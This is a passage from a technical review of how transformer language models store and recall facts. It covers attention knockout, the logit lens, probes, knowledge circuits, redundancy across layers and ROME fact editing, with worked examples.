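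Using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model that the model completed correctly, the researchers blocked the final token's attention to selected words in every head of nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the final token before the subject's information does. The order was the same for prompts that mentioned the relation before the subject.

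Blocking tests whether the model needs a particular path, which restoring a hidden state can't do. But information can also reach the answer indirectly. The hidden state at "owned" may have taken in information from "Music" several layers earlier, in which case some of the 35% to 45% reflects information about the subject that passed through the relation's tokens.

Some of these paths may carry guesses rather than recalled facts, because the GPT-2 XL prompts are probably the same set in which Saynova and colleagues later found many giveaway cues.

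### Two ways to read a hidden state

Knowing that something important travels from the subject to the final token doesn't tell us what it is. The logit lens is a quick way to find out. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and treats it as if it came from the last layer:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}(W_U\,h^{(l)})$$

The model uses the matrix $W_U$ at the end to score every token in its vocabulary. In the toy model from earlier, the lens gives "Seattle" a probability of 27% before the MLP layer, where the hidden state is $(2, 1)$, and 95% after it, where the state is $(3, 6)$.

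The lens works because a hidden state is a running sum, so the middle layers and the last layer encode information in partly the same way. The approximation is worst in early layers, where a low score for "Seattle" may mean that the information is missing or that it is present in a form the last step can't use.

A linear probe avoids this problem by learning the code. An experimenter collects hidden states with known labels, such as landmarks inside and outside the United States, and trains a simple classifier on them while leaving the model unchanged:

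$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

If the classifier also works on landmarks it was not trained on, the hidden states contain the information. Ravfogel and colleagues used a tool of this kind, a linear map, to read attributes off hidden states.

A probe can succeed where the lens fails, but it can also find information that the model never uses. Suppose the toy model's hidden states had a third number that was high for American landmarks, and that nothing later in the network depended on it. The lens would miss this number, but a probe would find it and classify the landmarks perfectly. Choe and colleagues give this limitation of probes as the reason researchers moved to interventions such as causal tracing.

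### Filling the subject with attributes

Geva and colleagues applied the lens to the last subject token and listed the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's list included Marvel, Ultron, armor, Tony and Stark. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's list included football, NFL and quarterback. To measure this across many subjects, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each one, removed common words, and counted how many of the 50 words appeared in the remaining text. They called this measure the attributes rate.

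At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to almost 50%. In the input embeddings, even the token with the highest rate in each name averaged only 19% in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J, so most of the attributes must come from the layers in between.

To find out which kind of layer supplied these attributes, the researchers set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers at that token to zero. In GPT-2 XL, removing early MLP layers cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention cut it by less than 30%. This is stronger evidence for the first stage than tracing provided, because it measures what the hidden state contains as well as its effect on one answer.

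However, the attributes rate is a loose measure of knowledge. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes Indonesia and Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok. A word can count because it belongs to the same general topic, even if the model doesn't know how it relates to the subject.

### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how the early MLP layers produce an attribute in one narrow task. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

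The model can't attach "basketball" to "Michael" or "Jordan" alone, because many people share each name, so it has to look up the sport using the full name. The first attention layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token. Over the next few layers, the MLPs turn the combination into a hidden state from which a linear projection can extract the sport.

To isolate this lookup, the researchers extracted five consecutive MLP layers and gave them little more than the sum of the name's token vectors. The layers still identified the sport for 86% of athletes in a filtered set. Guessing would be right about a third of the time if the three sports were equally common.

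The researchers ruled out some simple explanations of what the individual neurons in the stack were doing, but by their own account they mostly failed to find the right one. The sport became gradually easier to read over layers 2 to 6, and no single layer was responsible. Cutting the connections between these layers broke the lookup, so they were not simply repeating it in parallel.

Nanda and colleagues suspect there may be little structure to find in how the early MLP layers look up facts. Learning to add numbers involves a rule whose steps one might recognise inside a network, but an athlete's name and sport are mostly an arbitrary pair, so a network can store the link in any way that gives the right output. They recommend treating the early MLP layers as a large table that converts names into useful vectors, much as the embeddings do for single tokens, and studying those vectors rather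 than how the layers produce them.

That advice is based on one kind of fact in one model, and a failed search is weak evidence that there is no structure. Yona and colleagues later found neurons in early layers tied to individual famous entities in Qwen2.5-7B, though far fewer in other model families. Still, the athlete study shows that researchers can identify the layers that perform a lookup without being able to tell which neurons hold which fact. Anyone trying to make a model unlearn a fact at the lookup stage would face the same difficulty.

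### How attention extracts the answer

By the third stage, the subject's hidden state contains many attributes, and the model must select one. Geva and colleagues applied the lens to what each attention layer added at the final token and checked whether the top word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, the two matched in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers.

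Extraction depended on both parts of the prompt. Blocking the final token from attending to the subject lowered the attention layers' extraction rate to 30.2%, and blocking it from attending to the other words lowered the rate to 31.5%. Giving the attention layers hidden states from early in the network, before the subject had collected its attributes, cut the rate by up to half, so the third stage seems to rely on the first.

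Attention also extracted the answer even though many other words ranked higher in the subject's hidden state. Just before an extraction, the answer's average rank there was about 1,000, within the top 2% of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. In the attention layer's output, it ranked first.

A head can do this because its output is more than a weighted copy. What it takes from a subject token with hidden state $h$ is

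$$\alpha\,W_{VO}\,h$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $W_{VO}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. The weight determines how much the head takes from the subject, and the matrix determines which attributes get through. If the matrix of one head passes on sports and little else, that head will turn a hidden state full of facts about Michael Jordan into "basketball".

Some factual knowledge may be in the attention weights. Geva and colleagues examined these weights directly and found that for 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads. The percentages are approximate because the analysis used the raw embeddings of the names instead of the processed hidden states that heads receive. Still, they are evidence against a strict division in which MLP layers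 store facts and attention only moves them.

### Adding up weak evidence

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that recall in Pythia-2.8B is less tidy than the three-stage account suggests. That account makes the relation seem like a database query, which retrieves one entry and ignores the rest. The researchers used direct logit attribution, which applies the idea behind the logit lens to one component at a time. Because the last hidden state is a sum, they could calculate how much each head and MLP layer added to each word's score. They also split each head's contribution by the token it came from.

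Four kinds of component raised the right answer. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they work like this:

- Subject heads draw on "Colosseum" and promote things related to it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads draw on "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- MLP layers at the final token also promote countries in general.

Most of these contributions would not be enough alone. The table shows why the sum can be, with invented scores for three words:

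| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 | 47% |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47% |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 2 | 79% |

The subject can't separate Italy from Rome, and the relation can't separate Italy from Spain. Only Italy gets support from both.

Subject heads can also promote attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still promoted "basketball". This is hard to explain if the model extracts only the relevant attribute. It is consistent with the lists of likely next words, which often contained other facts about the subject and other answers of the right type.

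Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten predictions. Direct logit attribution also misses indirect effects, such as one head changing what a later head does. Their preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Addition and selection may well occur together, with the relation affecting how strongly each head draws on the subject.

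Their account also suggests why Meng and colleagues needed two edits to change an association in both directions. To get from "Space Needle" to "Seattle", MLP layers recognise the first name and attention heads extract the second. Training on that route doesn't improve the opposite one, which would have to start by recognising "Seattle".

### Circuits that combine heads and MLP layers

If several heads and MLP layers contribute to each answer, it makes sense to look for the whole network of components at once. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, represented GPT-2 medium as a graph in which every head and MLP layer is a node, and an edge connects each component to the later ones that use its output. They removed one edge $e$ at a time and measured the loss:

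$$S(e) = \log P(o) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o)$$

An edge stayed removed if removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct object $o$ by less than a threshold. The remaining edges formed a "knowledge circuit" for that type of fact.

The circuits contained less than 10% of the graph. On the examples used to build them, they put the right answer in the top ten 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. Random circuits of the same size never did. Performance varied a lot by type, from 100% for capital cities to 20% for the colour inside a fruit. (The examples also included linguistic patterns and social stereotypes as well as facts.)

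On new examples, some circuits did better than the whole model. For the official language of a country, the model had the right answer in its top ten 16% of the time, and the circuit did 75% of the time. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components had been adding noise. Alternatively, the circuit may promote languages in general. There are few common official languages, so a circuit that ranked all of them higher would often get the right one into the top ten without using any information about the country.

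One study traced the fact "The official language of France is French" in detail. At the final token, "French" became the top word under the lens after MLP layer 17. That layer's inputs included the outputs of two attention heads in layer 14. One head drew on the relation and produced words such as "language", while the other drew on "France" and already had "French" in its output. Attention heads in layers 18 and 20 strengthened the answer further. The rank of "French" had been improving gradually through the earlier layers, so the model did not extract the answer at a single point.

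Another prompt shows how the transfer can fail. For "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" had built up before layer 15, but a head in that layer passed on "Malaysian", and the model answered incorrectly. The model apparently had the right information but didn't carry it through to the answer, though one example can't show how often that happens.

### Where early attention seems to dominate

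The studies so far used GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. The most direct challenge from another family comes from the Qwen-based models, in which Choe and colleagues saw a larger role for early attention. Their freezing test, which had pointed to MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave much the same result in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
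|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, attention matters less in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for attention doesn't differ consistently between the model families either. GPT-2 Large had a strong early attention effect, and the zeroing results for one Qwen-based DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights were inconsistent.

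The pattern followed the base model, since the DeepSeek model built on LLaMA showed no clear early attention effect. Choe and colleagues could not identify the cause. If early attention mostly combines the tokens of a name, as in the athlete study, the three stages could still be the same across models.

### Experts spread across the layers

In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tried to find which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for a fact. They used a common weakness of language models, which may answer a question correctly in some languages and not in others. For instance, they asked which species people first associate with stone tools (*Homo habilis*). They looked for experts that the model used more when it was right than when it was wrong, and excluded those that it used for many different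 questions.

The search found an average of about 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air, out of 5,760, and 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, out of 6,144. The researchers disabled them and asked again. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong:

| Experts disabled | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
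| A random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The experts are thus fairly specific to the question. They were spread widely over the layers, which doesn't look like one compact lookup stage. But the search left out the first five or six layers and averaged over every token in the question and answer, so its results don't show whether an expert helped to enrich the subject, extract the answer or do something else.

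Steering the model toward the same experts in languages where it had failed did not help. This is expected if recall is a sequence of steps, because an expert can't supply a fact unless earlier layers have prepared the right input. The results also apply only to facts that the model recalls unreliably, because disabling experts worked much less well when the model had been right in more than 80% of languages.

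### When the subject can see the question

In diffusion language models, the subject's tokens can attend to a relation that comes later in the prompt. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that LLaDA-8B recalls facts differently from autoregressive models.

The researchers restricted which tokens the subject's tokens could use in the first attention layer. The layer kept 84% of its effect on recovering the answer when the subject's tokens could use only the words of the relation, and 21% when they could use only one another. The 84% figure is rough, with a standard error about a fifth of its size. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, restoring this attention layer alone scored 0.24, restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 alone scored 0.78, and restoring both scored 0.94.

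The relation therefore reaches the subject before the MLP layers look up the fact, so the lookup can be specific to one question instead of covering everything about the subject. The process also works in reverse, since the same early layers did the lookup at the object's tokens when the researchers hid the subject and left the object visible. However, the lookup depends on the wording of the relation, so two phrasings of one question may reach the fact through different hidden states.

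### Facts that depend on the year

A fact triple assumes that the subject and relation determine the object, but "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single answer without a year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. The study used four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families. It included only facts that the model got right for at least two years with different answers.

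In attention knockout tests, the model's predictions got worse when the subject's tokens could not attend to the year in the early-to-middle layers, or when the final token could not attend to it from the middle layers onwards. Blocking the relation's tokens from attending to the year had little effect.

The first route changes what the model looks up about the subject. When the researchers took the hidden state at "Ronaldo" from a prompt about one year and inserted it into a prompt about another, the score of the first year's team rose, the score of the second year's team fell, and other teams' scores barely changed. A general "2010" vector, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The subject's hidden state had become specific to this player in this year, whereas the original first stage produces a general list of attributes. As in the diffusion model,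 the lookup seems to use whatever the subject's tokens can attend to.

The relation then affects which heads read that hidden state. Niwa and colleagues selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when they swapped the relation, and removed what those heads read from the last subject token. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for other heads that made similar contributions. This is good evidence that the relation selects which heads read the subject, alongside the addition that Chughtai and colleagues described.

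On the second route, the final token receives the year directly, and MLP layers select the answer. Adding one year's attention signal to a prompt about another year recovered 37% to 49% of the difference in score between the two answers. When the researchers froze the MLP layers at the final token, the same addition recovered at most 1%. These late MLP layers help choose between two answers of the same type, whereas in Pythia they had seemed to promote only a general type of answer.

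The effects of the two routes are close to additive. Niwa and colleagues left one route open at a time and measured how far it raised the right answer above a competitor. The sum of the two effects was within 5% of the effect with both open in three models, and 7% below it in the DeepSeek model. Together, the routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's total effect, so some of the information travels through other tokens.

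The share of the combined effect that comes through the subject depends on the relation. It was 64% to 75% for political offices and other positions, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. It must also depend on word order. In "Cristiano Ronaldo's team in 2010 was", the year comes after the subject, so it cannot affect the answer through the subject's tokens. Niwa and colleagues tested only prompts that begin with the year.

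## Is a fact stored in one place or in many?

If several layers contribute to a fact, its storage could be distributed, meaning the model needs every part, or redundant, meaning any one of several parts is enough. For example, two people's knowledge of a phone number is distributed if each knows half of it and redundant if both know all of it. These are the AND gate and the OR gate from activation patching, and one model can combine them.

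A small calculation shows how they differ. Suppose a model is choosing between Paris and Seattle. Paris starts with a score of 3 and Seattle with 0, and two components, A and B, can raise Seattle's score. The table gives the probability of Seattle:

| Arrangement | Both working | A removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed: A and B each add 2 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Redundant: A and B each add 4 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
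| Backup: A adds 4, and B adds 4 only if A is missing | 73% | 73% | 5% |

Removing one part of a distributed fact is enough to change the answer, although the other part still favours Seattle slightly. If the fact is stored redundantly, removing it requires finding both copies. The backup arrangement is the most misleading for an experimenter, because A alone supplies the fact in a normal run, yet removing A appears to have no effect.

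### Finding the layers a subject needs

Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

The first step is to find the layer where the model finishes processing the subject. The hidden states at the subject's tokens after some layer are copied unchanged into all higher layers, so the subject gets no further processing while the other tokens are processed as usual. If the copied states come from too early a layer, the model produces something like "The". In the Merkel example, layer 9 is the earliest at which the model still answers "German".

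Next, they test which of the layers up to that point the model can do without. They use a second prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". They feed Merkel's embeddings directly into a higher layer and fill the subject's positions in the skipped layers with hidden states from the Gates prompt. Any information that reaches other tokens from those positions then favors the wrong answer.

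Jumping straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so that jump is too long. Jumping to layer 4 still gives "German". From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search continues this way until the subject needs no more processing. The researchers call the layers it has visited a minimal path.

They then repeat the search without requiring the path to end by layer 9, which often turns up a different path that also works. They ran both searches on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all with one-token answers that the model gave correctly:

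| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average steps in the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different working path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

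The step counts include the embedding, so a typical main path in Llama has about five layers. Hochman and colleagues' description of recall as non-contiguous fits Qwen better than Llama, where two-thirds of the main paths run through the lowest layers without skipping any.

### Distributed within a path, redundant across paths

Within a path, the computation seems to be spread across layers, because skipping one more layer stops the model from giving the correct answer. But a layer may be necessary without holding a piece of the fact. It may instead join "Angela" to "Merkel", or convert information into a form that later layers can use.

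The work looks redundant across paths, but the figure of about 80% is weaker evidence for separate copies of a fact than it seems. The search only required the two paths to differ, so they could still share layers. If one path used layers 0, 1, 4 and 8 and the other used layers 0, 1 and 12, damage to layer 1 would disable both. The alternative paths do rely more on deeper layers. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative also produced the right answer, so the layers are to some extent interchangeable.

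The last hidden state on a path doesn't always contain all the information needed to produce the answer. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only that state to the higher layers and used the wrong subject everywhere below, Llama failed on 44.5% of the main paths and Qwen on 56.1%. In those cases, useful information must also have moved from the subject to later tokens at earlier layers. For about 15% of paths, this information was needed from as early as layer 0, before the model could plausibly have looked up the answer. Perhaps the subject's identity was passed to the later tokens and part of the lookup happened there.

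The search is greedy, taking the longest jump available at each step and never backtracking, so it can miss working paths. The researchers therefore treat their count as a lower bound on redundancy. They also say it is unclear whether models use the deeper paths in normal runs. These paths may be leftovers from training that work only when an experimenter forces the model to use them.

The researchers checked their method by filling the skipped layers with the most recent state on the path instead of states from the wrong subject. The main paths barely changed, but the alternative paths ended about four layers deeper in Llama and three in Qwen. The number of steps seems fairly robust, but the location of the alternative path depends on how the skipped layers are filled, which is another reason for caution.

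### Models compensate for damage

A backup might be detectable only after another part of the model is disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for backups in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 CounterFact prompts, they disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output at the final token with its output on other prompts.

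Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance: how much the layer directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer in a normal run, and how far that logit falls when the layer is disabled. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since disabling a layer can also disrupt the layers above it.

Part of the compensation came from another attention layer. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally *lower* the score of the leading answer but lowered it less when the attention layer was disabled. Together, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss when the disabled layer was in the middle of the network. If such a layer normally added 3 to the answer's logit, disabling it would lower the logit by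 only about 0.9.

This model had such backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can compensate.

Not all of this compensation is redundant storage. An MLP layer that suppresses the leading answer less isn't a second copy of the fact. Attention layers 18 and 20 may also read the same hidden state at the subject, in which case the fact would be stored only once. Still, the experiment shows that a component can matter a lot in normal runs even if disabling it does little harm.

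Layers also counteract one another in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the running sum with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the two partly cancelled. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

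Some of what a layer writes disappears almost immediately, which complicates the idea that successive layers simply accumulate facts about a subject. A feature found in a layer's output may therefore not last long enough to influence the answer. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, the model used in much of the early work on localisation.

### Several sets of neurons for one fact

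*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) proposed that two sets of knowledge neurons can hold the same fact, so that the model needs at least one of them to be active. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended the idea to more and larger sets. They grouped strongly connected knowledge neurons, then kept the groups that could support the answer alone.

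In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b, the answer's probability fell by less than 20% as long as one group remained active, but by roughly 40% to 60% when the researchers suppressed every group they had found. This sudden drop at the end is expected if the groups act like an OR gate, although the method favours this result by keeping only groups that work alone. Because about half the probability remained, other parts of the model must also have been contributing.

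According to Chen and colleagues, each of these groups also helps to store other facts, so deleting all the groups for one fact could damage several others.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found a different kind of division. They tested the same facts through different tasks, such as open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. For each combination of fact and task, they trained on-off switches for the model's MLP neurons and attention heads to find a small group of components whose removal would impair performance on that combination and little else.

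It found such groups in all four models it tested. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the group for a country's official language cut accuracy on the chosen task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, or on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%.

Removing a task's own components did less damage when the model reasoned in writing before answering. On questions about which country a landmark is in, the removal lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging group from a *different* task did more damage with reasoning, lowering accuracy by 11% to 31%, compared with at most 8% for direct answers. The model apparently draws on several of these groups when it reasons.

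The results don't rule out a store that all the tasks share. Removing that store would disrupt every task, and the search penalised this, so the groups it found would not include the store. The groups might be separate copies of the fact or separate routes to one copy.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

Most of these experiments replace activations or switch components off. The weight swaps of Nief and colleagues instead test which *weights* a model needs to recall a fact from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts). For each weight matrix $c$ and each token $t$, the researchers choose the version from before or after fine-tuning:

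$$W_c(t) = \begin{cases} W_c^{\text{old}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ W_c^{\text{new}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model that Zendaya co-starred with Timothée Chalamet in an invented film. An experimenter can use the fine-tuned weights only on the tokens of "Zendaya" and the original weights on all other tokens. If the model still answers "Chalamet", the fine-tuned weights must have added the information at her name, and the original weights could extract it.

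The experimenter can also use the new weights only at the last token of the prompt. The hidden state at "Zendaya" then contains nothing from the fine-tuning, so a correct answer must come from the weights used at the last token.

Each route worked alone in some cases, but in others the model needed both. The route through the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, while the route through the name seemed strongest in GPT-2 XL. The same type of fact can therefore behave like an OR gate in one model and more like an AND gate in another.

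To find out which weights matter at the last token, Nief and colleagues used the fact that models usually learn an association in only one direction. They trained one model on the film pairs in both orders and another on the same kind of text without the order they would test, so the second model learned the task but not the answer.

They then moved weights from the first model to the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, moving the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network and the attention output matrices restored most of the missing knowledge. These MLP layers are much later than the ones causal tracing usually highlights. So at least for newly learned facts, the weights at the early site are not always the only ones that matter.

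The main tests used invented records in a few fixed formats and counted an answer as correct if it was among the top five predictions. When the researchers trained Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, each route alone recovered less of the new knowledge, though the two together still recovered nearly all of it. Fine-tuning might also store facts in different places than the original training does.

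### Roles change during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed 160 facts through 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B (copies saved during pretraining). At each checkpoint, they traced which attention heads and MLP layers contributed to the model's predictions. They then sorted these components by whether each contributed to predictions in general, mainly to names, to one relation, or to a single answer.

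The number of contributing heads rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. Heads specific to one answer increased from 11 to 99, but the set of heads in this group changed a great deal. Between the last of the 40 checkpoints and the finished model, the overlap was only 0.2 (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either). Two groups of 100 heads with that overlap would share about 33.

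This is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because more than two-thirds of the training took place between the last checkpoint, at 838 billion tokens, and the finished model, at about 2.7 trillion. A head also leaves the group if it starts to help with other facts, even if it still helps with the original one. Hakimi and colleagues found that specialised heads tended to take on more general roles.

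MLP layers kept their roles more consistently than attention heads did. But the study tracked each MLP layer as a single component, so it could not detect whether a fact had moved to different neurons within a layer.

Researchers can also test whether different tasks use the same store by tracking a model during training. If they do, a model that has learned a fact through one task should soon be able to use it in any other task it can already perform. Elhelo and colleagues checked this across 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the fact did not appear in the other task by the expected checkpoint. Facts that the model first produced in an open answer carried over much better than those it first picked from a list, as one would expect, since recognising an answer can require less knowledge than producing it.

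### The same facts in different weights

Mathematical constructions show that models can give the same answers while storing their facts in entirely different places. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can recall $R$ facts about each of $N$ subjects if its embeddings have

$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

entries. As in the one-layer models they trained, the facts are in the embeddings and a small MLP selects the answer, but here each relation has its own block. With two relations, the embedding for the Space Needle might contain one block for Seattle and another for the United States. The embeddings grow slowly as the model learns about more subjects, and squaring $N$ only about doubles their length.

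The transformer can also do this without an MLP, but it then needs one attention head per relation and slightly longer embeddings, with $6R\log N + 6\log R + 1$ entries. Another construction uses short embeddings and stores the facts in the MLP as a lookup table whose width grows in proportion to $N \times R$.

In the lookup table, removing the units that recognise one combination of subject and relation would erase one fact. In the model with a small MLP, removing the units that select a relation would affect that relation for every subject. Erasing a single fact in that model would require changing a block of one embedding.

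The constructions also suggest why a model might keep several copies of a fact. A model can answer a question such as "What is the capital of the country that contains the Space Needle?" without writing down an intermediate step by storing the answers to two-step questions directly in the subject's embedding. With 16 relations, each subject would need 16² = 256 answers. The embedding of every American landmark would then contain "Washington, D.C.", and correcting it in one embedding would leave the others unchanged.

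These are proofs of what a transformer can do. Training may lead large models to something else, or to a mixture.

### What this predicts for editing and removal

Successful edits are poor evidence for either kind of storage. In the earlier example with A and B, changing A to support Paris instead of Seattle gives Paris a lead of 7 to 4 in the redundant arrangement and 5 to 2 in the distributed one. The model answers Paris with a probability of 95% in both cases, so the edit works equally well, even though B still supports Seattle.

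That remaining support matters when a different question relies on B more than on A. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found that OLMo-7B stored copies of facts learned in fine-tuning in both early and late layers, and that the copies were useful for different questions.

If a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, it can answer which language people speak in his city, but it must retrieve "Tokyo" early enough to look up the language afterwards. If it learns instead that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, it can name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple, but it must get from the temple to Tokyo before it can use the new fact. Training only the early layers allowed the model to answer the first kind of question but not the second, and training only the late layers had the opposite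 result. An edit to one group of layers could therefore seem successful when tested with a direct question about the fact, yet fail on a question that combines the fact with another.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model stated a new fact correctly but still used the old one as an intermediate step in answering another question. In separate tests without any training, inserting a hidden state for the right intermediate answer into the early-to-middle layers raised accuracy from 0.03–0.06 to 0.20–0.26, compared with 0.22–0.34 when the question named the intermediate answer. Inserting it into late layers failed, so the new fact has to be available before the model begins the next step.

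If a model stores redundant copies of a fact, removing the fact should be harder than editing it, because removal adds no new answer to outweigh the remaining copies. Suppressing one copy may make the answer less likely on the tested prompt but leave another that the model can use in a different task or when reasoning in writing. If the fact is instead distributed across several parts of the model, disabling one necessary part should stop the model from giving the answer, but the remaining parts could still make the fact easier to restore.

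## Does editing a fact work because the right layer was found?

If the MLP weights in a middle layer store a fact, rewriting one matrix in that layer should be enough to change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME) to test this prediction, and took its success as evidence that causal tracing had found the right place. Later experiments complicated this conclusion by showing that ROME works almost equally well in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

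### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory that takes in a key and returns a value. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME uses a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that the key retrieves that value.

1. **The key, $k_*$.** The editor runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and records the activations of the chosen layer's neurons at the last subject token. The activations depend slightly on the preceding words, so ROME averages them over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens.
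2. **The value, $v_*$.** The editor searches by gradient descent for a vector $z$ that makes the model predict the new object when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search minimises

$$-\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid \text{prompt}) + D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place and $p'$ is the prompt "Space Needle is a". The first term rewards the new answer. The second penalises any change in how the model continues $p'$, so that the Space Needle remains a tower.

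3. **The update.** The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes which keys the layer usually receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Among matrices that return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$, the edited weight matrix changes the layer's other outputs least, measured by squared error.

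A small case shows what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let the key be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the new value $(1, 0)$. The key has length one, so the denominator is 1 and $\Lambda$ is $(1, 0) - (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, -0.8)$. The edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.4\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.24&0.32\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

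| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the edited subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to it | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (1, 0), overlapping with it | (1, 0) | (1.24, −0.48) |

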